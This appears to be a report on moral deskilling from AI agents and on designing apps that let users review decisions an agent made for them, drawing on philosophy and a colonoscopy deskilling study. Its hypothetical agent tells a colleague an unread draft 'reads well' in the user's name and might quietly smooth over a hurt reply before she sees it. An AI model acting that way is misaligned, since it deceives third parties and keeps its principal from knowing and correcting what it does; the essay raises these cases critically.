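# Moral deskilling from AI, and apps that keep people in touch with moral decisions made for them

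## What moral deskilling is and what these apps are meant to do

Moral deskilling is the loss of skill at moral judgement that may follow when people leave moral decisions to machines and so stop practising. One proposed remedy is an app, or a feature inside an AI assistant, that shows users the decisions software has made for them and keeps inviting them to confirm, question or change those decisions. Anyone building such an app needs some answer both to whether the loss is real and to whether the app would prevent it.

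### A week with a personal agent

Ruth, a hypothetical user, has a personal AI agent that answers her routine messages, declines invitations, buys household goods and handles requests for donations. In one ordinary week, it tells a colleague that his draft report reads well, although Ruth has not opened the file. It turns down a cousin's birthday dinner because Ruth once told it to keep weeknights free. It buys a grey kettle from the cheapest online seller. It gives £10 to a friend's sponsored run and archives an appeal from a flood charity.

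Some of these are automated moral decisions, meaning choices that software makes on the user's behalf and that affect other people's interests or the user's own values. The message to the colleague clearly is one, because it tells a small untruth in Ruth's name and he may send a weak draft to his manager as a result. The choice of the kettle's colour is not. Whether the choice of seller counts depends on the user. If Ruth tries to buy from shops in her own town, the purchase goes against something she cares about, but a neighbour with no such commitment could buy the same kettle and see no moral question in it. So a builder cannot sort the agent's choices into moral and non-moral from the transaction log alone. Archiving the flood appeal was a decision not to give, but it is easy to overlook because it moved no money and sent no message, and a list of completed actions would leave it out.

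The dinner is the most awkward case, because Ruth made the rule about weeknights herself, but the agent decided that this invitation fell under it. A person reading the invitation might have seen that it didn't, perhaps because the cousin is turning forty and has just moved back to town after a divorce. Spotting exceptions is a large part of good moral judgement, and people who give a standing instruction hand that part over without quite deciding to.

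### Moral skill and its loss

Moral skill is the learned ability to notice what matters morally in a situation, judge what to do and act on it. Ruth could fail at any of these steps. She might not notice that the cousin would be hurt, might notice but wrongly judge that a card would do, or might know that she ought to ring and keep putting it off. When the agent declines the invitation before she has read it, she has no chance to notice what matters.

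In *The Future of Military Virtue*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) treats moral skill in this sense as necessary for virtue but not sufficient. Following Aristotle, she holds that people can have practical moral knowledge and still lack virtue, because they act on that knowledge unreliably or only for nonmoral reasons. An app's makers therefore could not claim that keeping Ruth good at spotting the invitation that matters would also make her generous with her evenings.

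Moral deskilling is the loss of moral skill through lack of practice, in this case because machines make the decisions. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, compares it to flying. Airlines use autopilot for the uneventful parts of a flight but have pilots handle takeoff and landing, so that they stay in practice in case the autopilot fails.

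Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill at all because a machine did the task from the start. The term is used in medical education. *Educational strategies for clinical supervision of artificial intelligence use* discusses it alongside deskilling and "mis-skilling", the reinforcement of wrong habits by a machine's errors. Charles Ess applies the idea to morality, warning that AI systems undermine the opportunities people need to acquire virtues as well as to practise them. Deskilling and never-skilling may need different apps. Ruth has been declining invitations for twenty-five years and has skill to lose. If an agent has written her fifteen-year-old son's apologies since he got his first phone, he has little skill to preserve, and a tool that only exercises existing judgement would not help him much.

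Moral upskilling, the opposite of moral deskilling, is a gain in moral skill that a technology makes possible. Vallor's military examples are systems that give soldiers better information about the morally important features of a battlefield, or feedback on how well their patterns of decision-making fit norms of honour and restraint. The feedback system is similar to the app described at the start of this section.

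### From the machine shop to moral character

The idea of deskilling first came from sociologists of work. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that modern management separates the planning of work from its execution. A machinist at a lathe used to steer the cut with cranks and levers and judge it by hand, ear and eye. Automated machine tools moved those judgements into instructions that someone else prepared, and left the machinist to load the machine and watch it. Barker (1976) repeats an American union journal's description of the resulting worker as "an animated tool of the management". Anderson, Ling and Brophy, in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on Braverman's book, credit it with fifty years of research and debate. But Vallor points out that academics used the concept less once computers seemed to be creating about as much skilled work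 as they destroyed.

Vallor took from this literature a distinction between two reasons to regret deskilling. It can hurt workers, who lose pay, autonomy and power, and it can erode a skill that was worth having in itself. The second reason is why people mourn lost handicrafts even when the factory product is just as good. Vallor thinks it also applies to moral skill, and that moral skill is far more valuable than an artisan's. On that view, losing moral skill would matter even if machines made moral decisions as well as people do, or better.

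The 2013 argument was about officers who supervise autonomous weapons instead of deciding to use force themselves. Vallor (2015), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, extended it to moral character in general, using automated weapons, new media and social robots as cases. Vallor describes the effect of these technologies as ambiguous, with real potential for moral reskilling and upskilling, but judges that market and cultural forces at the time were unlikely to bring about the better outcomes. The earlier paper had already called deskilling an empirical question that depends on the context of use.

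Braverman's story fits Ruth badly in two ways, whatever one makes of the wider argument. First, an experienced machinist could keep the old knowledge for years after the new machines arrived, but the job that would have taught a successor disappeared at once. The machine shop is therefore at least as good an example of never-skilling as of forgetting. Second, the machinists did not choose the change, whereas Ruth installed the agent herself and can take any decision back from it at any time. That freedom makes an app a plausible remedy, but also a fragile one, because she can just as freely ignore a request for review.

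### The remedy

*Morality in the Machine Age*, a call for research proposals from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, gives the clearest early statement of the remedy for moral deskilling. The foundation worries that people will become passive consumers of choices that their machines have already narrowed. It holds that the most promising approaches would keep people from becoming "morally flaccid" by regularly querying them and by seeking ongoing opt-in or auditing.

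The foundation does not define those terms, and for Ruth they would plausibly mean quite different things. With querying, the agent would ask her before turning the cousin down. With ongoing opt-in, it would ask every few months whether it may keep handling donation requests at all. With auditing, Ruth would review on Sunday evening what it did that week. An app could do one of these and not the others.

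The foundation also said it would not fund fully autonomous machine intelligences, technology meant to replace human moral decision-making, or generic "AI morality monitors" with no specific context of ongoing human choice. The last exclusion is useful guidance for app builders because it favours reviewing decisions from the user's own life over general-purpose ethics exercises.

The call lacks evidence. It treats moral capacity as something like a muscle that will "atrophy" without use, and infers that regular questions will maintain it. The same foundation, Templeton World Charity Foundation, also funded a project led by Seth Lazar at the Australian National University. *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence* describes the grant of $233,680, which ran from July 2021 to June 2024. Lazar's team set out to establish why, and how much, anyone should worry about moral deskilling before proposing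 ways to reduce the risk.

In the rest of this report, a review app is an app or assistant feature that shows users decisions that software made for them and invites them to confirm, question or change them. Its decision record lists past decisions, with any reasons and alternatives the app gives. It also sends review prompts, which are messages that ask the user to look at a decision and respond. Ruth's record might show the cousin's invitation, the agent's reply, the weeknight rule the reply was based on and the option of accepting. The prompt might be a Sunday notification asking whether she wants to write to the cousin after all.

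### Why review is neither advice nor oversight

A person consults a moral advice app before making a decision themselves. Kolowich (2014), in *But Is That Ethical?*, reported that the Markkula Center had released one that year called Ethical Decision Making, which its makers hoped business leaders, hospital administrators and school officials would use as a guide. With an app like that, Ruth would read the invitation, think through her reasons with the software's help, and write to the cousin herself. With a review app, the agent has already decided, and often acted, by the time she looks.

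These apps can end up acting as moral advisors. If the record includes the agent's reason for declining, such as "because you have had a tiring month", Ruth reads that reason before she has formed her own. She may then fall into deference, accepting a verdict because of its source without understanding the reasons for it. So research on moral advisors is still relevant to how a builder words a prompt.

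Oversight is the other related practice, and it is easier to confuse with review because both can use the same screen, with a proposed action, a button to approve it and a button to stop it. But an overseer is there to catch the machine's errors and needs to be competent already, while a review app is supposed to build its user's competence. These aims call for different designs. A good oversight tool interrupts a person rarely, and only when something looks wrong. A review app that did the same would give Ruth almost no practice, so a review app may have good reason to ask her about decisions the agent got right.

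Vallor argues that supervisors deserve the authority to override a decision only if they have repeatedly made the same or similar kinds of decisions themselves, with a chance to learn from their mistakes and hear from experts. Someone who oversees dozens or hundreds of drones, with a fraction of a second for each veto, gets no such training. Ruth has more time. But Vallor also argues that supervising, approving or vetoing decisions takes a much narrower set of skills than making them, and "confirm or change" is approving or vetoing. If that is right, Ruth could review decisions faithfully for years and maintain only the narrower set. This is probably the most serious conceptual difficulty for review apps, and sending more prompts would not solve it.

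### Early criticism, 2012 to 2014

Unease about apps that decide or act for people in personal matters is older than AI agents. In July 2012 Evan Selinger, a philosopher, and Thomas Seager, a sustainability scientist at an engineering school, wrote in *Slate* about phones as "digital Jiminy Crickets", after the insect who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. According to Fulton Schools' *Are smart phone apps influencing our humanity?* (2012), a notice from Seager's university, the benefits of such apps were evident but the drawbacks were elusive, and the two wanted to know at what point the apps begin to diminish people's own abilities. The examples were mild by later standards. One, in the extract that accompanies Experientia's *Ethical decision-making apps damage our ability to make moral choices*, was an app in development that would let users find out whether they talk too much in meetings,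 but would leave the talking to them.

Jathan Sadowski, in The New Inquiry that October, worried more about delegation, arguing that people who hand small chores to a phone will, through inertia, hand it larger decisions too. Even an ethics app that was always right would harm its users, Sadowski argued, because they would never have to think a situation through. A sociologist replied in The Society Pages that people have always relied on friends, clergy and advice columnists. The sociologist added that whatever an app recommends, other people still react to what someone does, and their disagreement will force the person to think, but neither writer offered measurements.

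The reply was fair for apps that told people things, but it is much weaker for Ruth's agent. If the cousin writes back, hurt, the message goes to an inbox the agent answers, and the agent may smooth the matter over before Ruth hears about it. In that case, the feedback that was supposed to make her think doesn't reach her. A decision record would restore some of that feedback if it showed how people responded as well as what the agent did.

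By 2014, critics could point to apps that acted for their users. Selinger (2014), in *Today's Apps Are Turning Us Into Sociopaths*, examined BroApp, which sent automated daily texts to the user's partner. It came with twelve ready-made messages and switched itself off in places such as the girlfriend's home, where an automatic text would have exposed the deception. Selinger allowed that the app might be a parody. Romantimatic, a similar product, reminded people to contact the person they loved and supplied preset messages. Selinger thought it might be "a small sign of more ambitious digital outsourcing to come", a line that *Troubles We Must Not Refuse* quotes with approval, and an agent like Ruth's roughly fits that prediction. No review app can address part of the complaint, however, because the girlfriend believes that her boyfriend wrote to her, and she is just as deceived if he reads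 through his sent messages every Sunday.

### What a builder has to settle

Someone designing a review app for Ruth's agent has to answer the following questions. The order matters because a wrong answer to an early question can make work on the later ones pointless.

1. Is there a loss to prevent? Psychologists call the handing of mental work to an external aid cognitive offloading. If offloading a few invitations and donations costs Ruth no moral skill, the app is a well-meant nuisance. Both the philosophical argument and the studies of skill loss bear on this.
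2. Which decisions should the agent put to her, which should it merely report, and which should it handle without a word?
3. How should the record show what the agent decided, and will she actually open it in the first weeks?
4. What should a prompt ask, so that she judges the matter for herself and does not just tap "confirm"?
5. How can review last for months and years? Habituation, the weakening of people's response to a message they see repeatedly, works against every prompt the app sends.
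6. How would anyone know that it had worked? A high rate of confirmations will not settle it. An unaided test might: a measure of what Ruth can do when the machine's help is gone. Give her a month of invitations and no agent, and see whether she picks out the cousin's.

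## Whether handing over moral decisions should weaken moral skill

Seth Lazar's group gives two arguments that handing over moral decisions should weaken moral skill, both in its project description for the Templeton World Charity Foundation. The group thought AI technologies were too powerful and too new to wait for a study that follows people over years, so it proposed to check the reasoning first and to run experiments on its causal claims.

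### The argument from practice

1. Moral judgement is a kind of practical wisdom, a skill that people develop only through practical experience.
2. When machines make moral decisions, people miss the experience they need.
3. Therefore, handing moral decisions to machines undermines the acquisition of moral skill.

The conclusion is about acquiring skill, so it applies to Ruth's fifteen-year-old son, whose apologies the agent has always written. It doesn't yet apply to Ruth, who learned to handle relatives long before she had an agent. It would apply to her only if moral skill also fades when people stop practising. Many skills fade, but at very different rates, and we can't work out the rate for this one by philosophy alone. So far, the argument supports never-skilling better than deskilling.

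Practical wisdom is Aristotle's term for being good at working out what to do in particular cases, including those that no rule settles. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that people acquire it by habituation, which means repeatedly responding to real situations until the right actions and feelings come readily. In one of their military examples, a targeting system correctly classifies an enemy soldier as a lawful target but misses that he is bathing, which might make a human soldier hesitate. Ruth's agent made a similar mistake with the cousin's dinner, correctly classing it as a weeknight event but missing what else mattered about it.

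Wood and Rebera also think machines can't have this sensitivity, because nobody can write it down as rules. That is doubtful for current agents, which can often pick out a fortieth birthday and a recent divorce from a message. But the argument from practice doesn't depend on this claim, because if the agent gets better at spotting exceptions, Ruth has even less reason to look for them herself.

An opponent of premise 1 can distinguish moral judgement from moral behaviour. Behaving well under pressure surely takes practice, but perhaps people could learn to judge well from books, arguments and other people's cases. Lazar's group concedes that this makes its argument controversial. It replies that judging well requires sensitivity to the morally relevant features of a situation, which people are unlikely to have without much relevant experience. The group expected to show that almost everyone,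 not only followers of Aristotle, should accept this.

That was a plan in a grant document, not a result, but the reply is plausible for cases like Ruth's. She could read a book on family obligations and still skim past the line where the cousin mentions turning forty. The reply is a weaker argument for practising on one's own decisions, because a novel or a friend's account of falling out with her sister also trains people to notice things. A review app would then be one source of experience among several, and perhaps not the best.

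### Moral practice in the rest of the day

Adam Poulsen raises a simpler objection to Premise 2 in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a joint paper whose contributors answer separately. He argues that people who delegate moral decisions will still need and use their moral reasoning as long as they interact with other people. He compares the fear of moral deskilling to Socrates' fear that writing would make people forgetful, which he says nobody has ever shown to be true.

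The comparison with Socrates is the weaker half of this argument. Danaher, who does not oppose AI assistants, warns in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants* against using Socrates to dismiss their critics. Socrates's objection to writing looks foolish because readers now know what writing made possible, and nobody has that hindsight about AI assistants. Writing and assistants may also change people's thinking in quite different ways.

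The point about daily life is harder to answer. Ruth still has to decide whether to tell her son what she thinks of his friends, and whether to cover for a colleague who leaves early. Whether those decisions keep her good at the ones she has delegated depends on how far moral skill carries over from one kind of situation to another. Either possibility weakens the case for worrying about deskilling. If moral skill is general, these everyday decisions maintain it, and an agent that answers invitations does little harm. If it is specific, the harm is real but small, because Ruth gets worse at a task she no longer does.

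One possible answer is that people don't delegate at random. An agent takes over decisions that arrive in writing, and many of these concern absent people, such as the cousin or the families in the flood appeal. Ruth still makes the face-to-face decisions herself. If caring properly about absent people is a partly separate skill, she could lose most of her practice at it while still dealing with moral matters every day. This is a conjecture, but it suggests reviewing a different sample of decisions than a builder would choose by looking for high stakes.

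### Hovd's case for looking at institutions

Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, argues that moral skill is general, and uses this view against Vallor's worry about officers who supervise autonomous weapons. Vallor had argued that soldiers can acquire virtues such as courage and discipline only in actual war. Hovd replies that military virtue would then have nothing in common with ordinary courage, and civilians who had never fought would have no standing to judge an army, let alone control one. Most soldiers also see too little combat to form a moral habit from it alone.

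Hovd uses a test case that Vallor had also used. In March 1968 Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, came upon US soldiers massacring villagers at My Lai and landed between the advancing troops and the fleeing civilians. Hovd looks at Thompson's life before Vietnam. His family valued integrity and denounced the racism around them in Georgia, and he had been in the scouts and active in church. Hovd argues that it isn't hard to imagine someone with that background supervising autonomous weapons responsibly, even without Thompson's experience of war.

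Hovd still thinks moral deskilling can happen, but through changes in the institution around a person. When a basketball league changes its rules, a player's skills may count for less even though the player hasn't changed. Drones similarly changed the rules for armies by making air strikes cheap enough to use on a new scale. US government lawyers could defend the strikes by comparing them with earlier ones, but the comparison left out the effect on civilians who lived under armed aircraft for months. Individual operators may not see enough of the whole to judge that effect, so Hovd expects the most serious deskilling among military leaders and in the structures through which they decide. By the same reasoning, Hovd sees little problem with ethical knowledge moving from professionals' heads into technology and procedures, provided the institution keeps it.

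That last claim doesn't apply to private life. An army has a job to do, and it may not matter much which part of it has the ethical knowledge. The cousin wants Ruth herself to know that the birthday matters, and an agent that takes this into account for her is a poor substitute.

The point about scale still applies. Suppose Ruth gave her agent the weeknight rule during one crowded month, and the agent then applied it for a year to everyone who asked. Each refusal was reasonable, but together they amount to a policy of not seeing people, which Ruth never judged because she never saw the refusals as a whole. Her moral skill could be as good as ever, and exercises to sharpen it would not address the problem.

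### The argument from deference

Lazar's group takes its other argument from two tendencies, one in people and one in machines.

1. People tend to defer to automated systems.
2. AI systems tend to be inscrutable, in that they give reliable verdicts without showing how they reached them.
3. If people defer to inscrutable systems on moral matters, they will come to separate moral verdicts from the reasons for them.
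4. Moral skill includes skill with those reasons.
5. Therefore, handing moral decisions to such systems reduces moral skill.

The group leaves line 4 unstated but illustrates it well with an example in which an AI replaces a high court and rules for one side or the other without a written judgment. Lawyers would stop thinking through the reasons behind rulings and learn to predict the system's decisions instead. They might become very good at predicting them, but they would know less law.

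This argument doesn't assume that moral judgement comes only from experience. Someone who thinks people can learn it intellectually should find deference more worrying, because on that view people learn from reasons.

Premise 2 has aged, because the group wrote it before chatbots that explain themselves fluently were in common use. Ruth can now ask her agent why it declined the dinner and get a sensible explanation. Wood and Rebera maintain that large language models are still opaque, because neither users nor developers can trace how a given input led to a given output. The explanation may therefore not describe what produced the refusal.

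That would be a serious defect for an auditor, but it matters less for Ruth's moral skill, because a good reason is worth thinking about wherever it came from. However, she can also defer to the reasons in the record, so showing them repairs premise 2 without making her weigh them.

Danaher partly defends deference. He argues that a person who follows an unexplained recommendation still controls the decision to defer and understands the reasons for deferring. He sees serious trouble only when deference becomes completely automatic. But Ruth's reason for trusting the agent might be that it has rarely embarrassed her, and she learns nothing about the cousin from that. People accept that kind of ignorance about drug doses and train timetables. Anyone who thinks of moral questions the same way will reject line 4 and so won't be persuaded by the argument.

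The argument applies more to the review app than to the agent. Ruth can defer only to a verdict she is given, and she is given none when the agent silently declines a dinner. But the app might show her fifteen verdicts on a Sunday evening, each with a tidy reason and a "confirm" button.

### Attention as part of moral skill

Schuster and Lazar (2024) consider practice and deference together in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, a study of attention as one component of moral skill. The Templeton grant helped pay for the paper. They argue that people can direct their attention well or badly in four separate respects: what they attend to, how much, in what way, and for what reasons. A babysitter who stares at a phone all evening is negligent even if the child puts herself to bed and comes to no harm.

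They call good attention a skill because it has standards of success, people learn it through practice and feedback, and the tools people use shape it. For example, a child might stare at someone in a wheelchair, but an adult has learned from other people's irritation and appreciation how to take account of the person's needs without staring.

Schuster and Lazar criticize recommender systems, the software that ranks what people see on social media and other platforms. These systems mostly serve the platform's interest in keeping people engaged, but Schuster and Lazar would object even to one that always picked the right things. Its users would get less practice at choosing for themselves, and they would attend to things for the wrong reason. Someone who reads a depressed friend's posts only because the feed puts them at the top would stop when the ranking changed, and if that went on long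 enough, they would hardly count as a friend. Schuster and Lazar contrast this with a person who uses the feed because they care about the friend, and who would notice if the posts stopped.

They concede that their evidence of harm is indirect and correlational, and blame this partly on platforms that won't give independent researchers enough access. They accept that advertisers and politicians have always competed for people's attention, but think it is new for software to tailor its influence to each person and work on whole populations at once.

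The worry about practice is stronger for an agent like Ruth's than for a feed. A feed changes the order in which she sees her friends' news, whereas an agent that answers her messages may leave her with nothing to see. The commercial worry may be smaller, because a company that charges a subscription has less need to hold her attention. Schuster and Lazar hope that assistants built on language models could ask people what they value, explain their recommendations and keep users active in the choice. Their own objection might still apply to such an assistant, depending on how much of the noticing it left to the user.

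### Ferdman on surroundings that prevent practice

In a talk abstract, *AI, human-capacity habituation, and the deskilling problem*, Ferdman gives a structural account that focuses on whether people's surroundings allow practice at all, whereas the arguments so far have treated practice as something Ruth either does or neglects. Some AI environments offer the conditions people need to build a capacity, such as challenge and the need for discernment. Others are "capacity-hostile", because they narrow the range of things a person can readily do until those conditions disappear. Ferdman applies this to social, creative and physical capacities as well as moral ones, and accepts that automating repetitive tasks may not reduce people's skill.

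Ferdman singles out the capacity to will, which people need in order to cultivate any other capacity. Ruth needs it to take decisions back from the agent. She is free to do so whenever she likes, but it means repeatedly choosing the slower and more awkward course in surroundings that make the easy one effortless. If AI environments weaken the ability to make that sort of choice, her freedom to opt out becomes less useful to her each year.

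Ferdman and Hovd both focus on the environment, but Hovd thinks a person's character may stay intact while the environment makes it less effective, whereas Ferdman thinks the environment impoverishes the person. A builder could tell which is happening by testing Ruth without her agent, since she should cope about as well as she ever did on Hovd's account but struggle on Ferdman's. The abstract gives no threshold at which an environment becomes hostile, so we can't yet tell from it whether Ruth's agent creates a hostile one.

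### Whether losing a skill is a reason not to delegate

Even if delegation weakens some skill, Danaher doubts that this alone is an objection to it. He sets moral outsourcing aside as a separate topic, though he thinks parts of his discussion bear on it.

The mathematician Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances by increasing the number of operations people can perform without thinking. He compared thought to a cavalry charge, which should be saved for decisive moments. The critic Nicholas Carr answered that people who rely on automation won't be able to think when those moments come, because their minds will have weakened by then.

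Danaher accepts Carr's point that people get worse at the tasks they hand over. But since his bank's software began tracking his spending, Danaher has stopped keeping count in his head and saves more money than before. To object to handing over tasks in general, Carr would have to show that the decline spreads beyond the delegated task, or that it weakens an ability so valuable in itself that life would be much worse without it.

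Moral skill is a strong candidate for an ability that valuable. Danaher leaves it to individuals and social norms to decide which activities count. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes that people should avoid losing the skills that make up individual or collective autonomy. These include the general capacity to make informed decisions over a lifetime and the skills that democracy requires. The abstract also includes capacities that AI cannot simulate, with moral cognition as an example. This is the weakest of the three reasons to protect moral skill, because it would no longer apply once an agent handled the cousin's dinner well. Autonomy is a better reason, since how Ruth answers people largely determines whom she has in her life.

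Danaher also points out that habit, like automation, lets people act without thinking. Someone whose partner says "I love you" may say it back automatically, and few critics of automation object to that. He finds no fully satisfying explanation of why habit should be acceptable and automation not. Wood and Rebera's observation that something important can make people stop even when they aren't looking for it helps explain the difference. Ruth might be typing her usual refusal when she notices the word "fortieth". If the agent handles the reply, it may or may not notice the word, but Ruth has no chance to.

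### Delegation that frees people for harder moral work

Lazar's group endorses a moral version of Whitehead's thought. If robots ordered the groceries and cooked the meals, parents could be more involved with their children. Wood and Rebera reach a similar view by treating judgement as a finite resource that tiredness, overload and strong emotion use up. In their main scenario, a commander who expects an attack to overwhelm her should consider handing some tasks to a machine so that she can still judge the rest responsibly. They support this view with the scenario but offer no measurements.

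Danaher also cites psychological work by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir, who argue that people short of money or time concentrate so hard on the shortage that the rest of their thinking suffers. An assistant might free some of their attention, which is probably the best case for moral delegation. If Ruth were caring for a dying parent, an agent that dealt with her invitations could make her a better daughter, and a review app that sent her fifteen questions on a Sunday would be a nuisance.

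One difficulty, raised by Carr, is that nothing guarantees that Ruth will spend the hours she saves on her parent rather than on her phone. Another is a tension in the position of Lazar's group, which also argues that people gain expertise in hard cases by dealing with simple ones. If so, delegating the simple cases saves effort now but removes practice that people need for the harder ones. Wood and Rebera observe that a veteran commander needs little judgement for a decision that would drain a novice. Ruth, who already has the experience, can therefore delegate at less risk than her son, who will find each decision tiring until he has made many of them.

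### Why a loss would matter if the machine chose well

In a 1983 paper, Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied how people work with machines, described the "ironies of automation". One, which Lazar's group draws on, is that the better an automated system works, the more its operators' skill declines, and the more that skill matters when the system fails. Because the machine handles the easy cases, its failures leave people with difficult ones they have had no training for. Schuster and Lazar draw on another, which is that automated systems often still need supervision but make people less able and less inclined to supervise them. Drivers of partly automated cars, for example, stop watching closely enough to step in, sometimes with fatal results.

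Danaher gives a reason to discount this. People are now rarely cut off from their devices altogether, so preparing for it may be a waste of time. That is fair for outages, which are obvious when they happen. But an agent that wrongly declines the cousin's dinner sends a polite refusal and keeps working normally, so Ruth needs moral skill to notice the mistake.

Bainbridge's point no longer applies if the machine doesn't fail, but the argument from changing norms holds up somewhat better. Lazar's group notes that AI systems learn from past data and reproduce past values, so people must keep enough moral skill to correct them as norms change. The group would not leave this to a few specialists at the companies that retrain the models, because reasonable people differ about morals and specialists can't settle those differences for everyone. Ruth's own values also change. If she made the weeknight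 rule when her son was small, only she can judge whether it still fits the life she wants.

The last reasons for keeping moral skill would hold even if the machine never failed or fell behind. Vallor thinks moral skill is worth having in itself. Lazar's group adds an idea from Kant, that part of respecting people may be using moral skill when one's actions seriously affect their lives.

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, develops a similar idea for judges, doctors and citizens. Someone facing life in prison, or the refusal of a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what is at stake for them. When an AI decides instead, the person affected loses recognition respect, which means being taken seriously as a person in someone's deliberation. The people who handed over the decision also lose some of their dignity, because they no longer take effective responsibility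 for it. Susienka holds that both losses would occur even if human experts agreed that every decision was correct.

Susienka limits the claim to high stakes, and a weeknight dinner has much lower stakes than a prison sentence. But the claim also rests on an existing relationship, and that part does apply to the cousin. Danaher helps to mark the boundary in private life. A text saying that someone has arrived safely is valuable for its information, so a machine may as well send it. Other messages are valuable because the sender was thinking of the recipient at the time. For messages that are valuable for both reasons, Danaher suggests that people write at least some themselves.

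These last reasons are more about using moral skill than having it. Even if Ruth kept all her skill by practising on old cases every Sunday, the cousin would still have received a reply that nobody thought about.

### What a review app would have to preserve

If the argument from practice is right, the app has to take the user through whole decisions, from noticing what matters to finding out how the other person reacted. Ruth would need to see the invitation before she sees what the agent did with it. She would need to see ordinary cases too, since people learn from those. Lazar's group noted that asking for human input every time would defeat the purpose of automation, and suggested asking about a random sample of decisions.

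If the argument from deference is right, the app must keep Ruth's verdicts connected to her own reasons, and an explanation from the agent can't provide that connection.

On Schuster and Lazar's view, the app should preserve Ruth's own attention. If it picks out the three decisions most worth her time, it does the noticing for her. It could sometimes let her search an unranked record and see what she finds. A better sign of success would be Ruth asking after the cousin when no notification has mentioned her.

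To address Hovd's critique, the app must show Ruth how many times the agent has refused each person in a year, and under which instruction. Given the argument from changing norms, she must also be able to rewrite the instruction there and then. Bainbridge's point means the record must include decisions that look fine, because a polite refusal can be the failure Ruth most needs to catch.

On Ferdman's account, the app should protect Ruth's ability to permanently take back a kind of decision. That could conflict with its maker's interests. If review persuaded Ruth to answer all her own invitations again, a company that measures success by weekly use would count her as a lost customer.

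Reviewing a decision afterwards can't fully address the concern about respect. Ruth can apologise to her cousin on Sunday, but by then the cousin will have had the refusal for days and the dinner may be over. When a reply is valuable because Ruth has thought about it, the app would have to hold the agent's reply until she has read the other person's message.

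## What studies have found about skill loss and moral delegation

To show that Ruth had lost moral skill, a researcher would have to test her judgement without the agent, let her delegate to it for a long time, then test her without it again. The researcher would also need to test similar people who kept answering their own messages, because anyone's judgement can change over a year. The first test matters less for Ruth's son because he has little skill to lose. The researcher would need to find out whether he ends up with less skill than teenagers who write their own apologies.

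The best-known studies haven't measured whether relying on a machine weakens people's moral skill when they act without it. Some researchers took a machine away and tested people alone, but on finding growths in the bowel or solving equations. Others studied moral conduct and judgement, but while the machine was still involved or just after it was removed. People can behave quite differently with a machine beside them and be as capable as ever without it, so the moral studies can't establish deskilling, however large their effects. The studies of other skills used tasks very different from everyday moral decisions.

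### Experienced doctors with the software switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are better protected against bowel cancer. Hospitals now use software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined what happens to the rate on days when the software is off.

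Budzyń and colleagues used records from four Polish centres that had introduced the AI software in late 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the system automatically switched on for some days and off for others, so whether a patient got it depended on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

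If the result is right, it concerns finding adenomas, a skill these doctors already had before the software arrived. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, identified direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in this study.

The main weakness is that all four centres got the software within a few weeks of each other, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. For example, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations in the data nearly doubled. The later patients were also somewhat younger, and adenomas are much less common in people under 60. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against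 concluding that AI alone was responsible.

The fall in the adenoma detection rate remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. The later group also included more men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate. But the researchers could adjust only for what the centres had recorded. The reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of the patients, and the centres had not recorded withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends looking while drawing the instrument back out. A doctor who hurried this step would find fewer adenomas without having lost any skill.

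*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports another published objection, that the secondary measures did not fall significantly, as they should have if the doctors had become less skilled. This is only half convincing. The average number of adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, roughly the same proportion as the main result. The drop was not statistically significant (p=0.071), but a study of this size could easily miss a real effect. The figures for advanced adenomas support the objection better, because they hardly changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after). Perhaps the doctors got worse only at spotting small, subtle growths, or perhaps they didn't get worse.

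On days when the software was on, the detection rate was 25.3%, higher than on days without it but below the 28.4% that the same doctors had managed before they had any software. The drop from 28.4% could be chance. If it isn't, either the patients had changed or the doctors were less careful whether or not the software was on.

### Lost skill or less effort

Even if the fall is real and the software caused it, it is doubtful that the doctors lost a skill through lack of practice. They still did nearly half of the later examinations without AI, and the period after the introduction lasted about three months. It's hard to believe that a skill built over 27 years would decay that fast in people who were still using it several days a week.

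Budzyń and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which people who get used to relying on such a system become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while detection software was running, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Those effects concern effort and attention, so a doctor who has stopped looking hard may be able to start again as soon as someone gives her a reason to.

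A review app would need a different remedy for each explanation. If Ruth is out of practice, she needs cases to practise on. If she skims her sister's message because she now assumes something else is reading it too, more cases may not help, and telling her clearly which messages the agent will not handle might do more good.

Later research on colonoscopy has had mixed results. Okumura and colleagues ran a prospective study at a single centre from 2021 to 2023, with detection software in half of the examination rooms, to see how it affected doctors' learning. The accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a reassuring signal. Three years is a far better period than three months for studying skill. But the study covered only one centre, and doctors who are still learning may gain from a tool that makes experts complacent.

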